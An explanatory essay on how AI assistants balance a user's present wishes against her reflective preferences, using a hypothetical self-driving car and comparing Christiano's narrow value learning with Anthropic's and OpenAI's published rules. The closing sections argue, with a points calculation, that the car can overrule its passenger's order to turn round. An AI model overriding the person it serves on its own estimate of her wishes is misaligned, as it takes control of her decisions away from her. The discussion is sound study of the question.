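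Christiano says that systems limited to what people can judge for themselves "only have as much foresight as the user". Suppose Ruth's car asks every working evening whether she would like to stop at the gym, and she always says "tomorrow". Skipping it once hardly matters, but after five years and some 1,250 evenings, she might wish the car had insisted. A narrow learner would have done what she asked every evening without ever satisfying her considered wish.

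Christiano proposes making the user wiser. Other AI assistants could help her judge a proposal, she could take days over a decision that an AI makes in seconds, and she could delegate some decisions to people she trusts. This would work for Ruth's choice of career, but she can't take days to decide whether to leave the motorway at the next exit. Christiano intends the approach to last only until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable than it is today.

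The approach also gives up some of the benefits of greater capability. In Christiano's picture, the system doesn't take an action if people can't understand how it would help them. A superintelligence might find an option that suited Ruth both now and on reflection, but it couldn't take it unless somebody could explain the option to her or her advisers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their chatbots

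Companies that sell chatbots have had to write their own rules for going beyond a request. Anthropic published a new set in January 2026, and its model uses them during training to criticize and revise its own answers (Fortune, 2026). The previous set, from 2023, was a list drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* tells Claude to consider five things about the person it is helping:

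| What Claude should consider | Anthropic's example |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from |
| Final goals | Someone who asks for help with one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs |
| Unstated standards | Claude shouldn't switch to another programming language |
| Autonomy | If the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should try to do it her way |
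| Wellbeing | If the user says her boss will fire her unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address her stress |

The first three mostly concern what the person means now. Wellbeing adds something like her extrapolated preferences. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing, and to encourage people to rely on it only in ways they "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to become a better programmer should get help learning how. The constitution also warns Claude against flattery, which is sensible because users rate flattering chatbots highly.

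Anthropic gives Claude no formula for weighing wellbeing against autonomy. It generally prefers to train good judgement rather than strict rules, because rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw. It tells Claude not to be paternalistic or assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. The example of the disputed bug suggests that a user's decision about her own affairs usually stands after Claude has voiced its concerns. Safety and ethics generally take priority over helpfulness, so a user can't use her autonomy to get help hurting someone else.

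Under the constitution, Claude should comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause or stop an action, even if it is confident that it is right, and should express any disagreement openly. Anthropic reasons that stopping is rarely harmful and that the ability to stop an AI system is an important safeguard. But stopping a car in the middle lane of a motorway is dangerous, so a designer who wanted a car to always obey an order to stop would first have to make sure that it always had a safe way to do so.

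OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, put more emphasis on who gave an instruction. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec sets out how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. When OpenAI released the February 2025 version, it described a chain of command that puts its own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, within limits OpenAI sets.

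The same version says models should help users "make their own best decisions". A model shouldn't steer people with its own agenda, but it should try to understand their goals, clarify their assumptions and offer critical feedback. A car that followed this guidance might point out that Ruth hasn't exercised for a month, but it wouldn't drive her to the gym.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently. Anthropic says so in the constitution's preface. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's document a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it.

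### Turning back from the appointment

Suppose Ruth's car is driving her to see the doctor about her blood test. She loses her nerve and tells it to turn round. The surgery has no other appointment for three months and won't see her by video. On reflection she would want to go. The car can't both take her there and take her home, so it faces a conflict of acceptability.

| How the car decides | What it does | Which preferences prevail |
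|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | Turns round | Current |
| Infers fixed preferences from past orders | Drives on if she has nearly always kept her appointments | Current, as her past orders show them |
| Serves what her parts would agree on after long thought | Drives on | Extrapolated |
| Narrow value learning | Tells her about the three-month wait, then turns round if she still wants to | Current, after correcting mistakes she recognizes |
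| Short-term preferences on reflection | Drives on, unless on reflection she would want it to obey her | Extrapolated |
| Follows Anthropic's or OpenAI's approach | Gives its honest opinion, then probably turns round | Usually current, in her own affairs |

Most of the practical approaches therefore let Ruth's present wish prevail once she has heard the relevant facts. One argument for this is that the car may be wrong about her. It may put the chance that she is merely frightened at 95% because its model of her situation omits the message her brother has just sent her from a hospital.

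Even a car with an accurate model should often turn round if Ruth wants to decide for herself. Suppose that, by her extrapolated preferences, she loses 4 points by missing the appointment if she really would want to go, and 3 points by being driven there against her will, whether or not she would want to go. If *p* is the car's estimate of the probability that she would want to go, she loses 4*p* points on average if it obeys and 3 if it overrules her. The car should overrule her only if *p* is above 75%.

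A more capable car could become more certain of what she would want and push *p* close to 1. But if she would lose 5 points by being overruled, obeying would be better even if the car were certain. Now suppose she would lose 20 points by missing the appointment, because the doctor suspects something that can't wait three months, and would again lose 3 by being overruled. Then the car should drive on whenever *p* is above 15%. The car can reasonably follow Ruth's present wishes in most daily decisions and still override them in that one.
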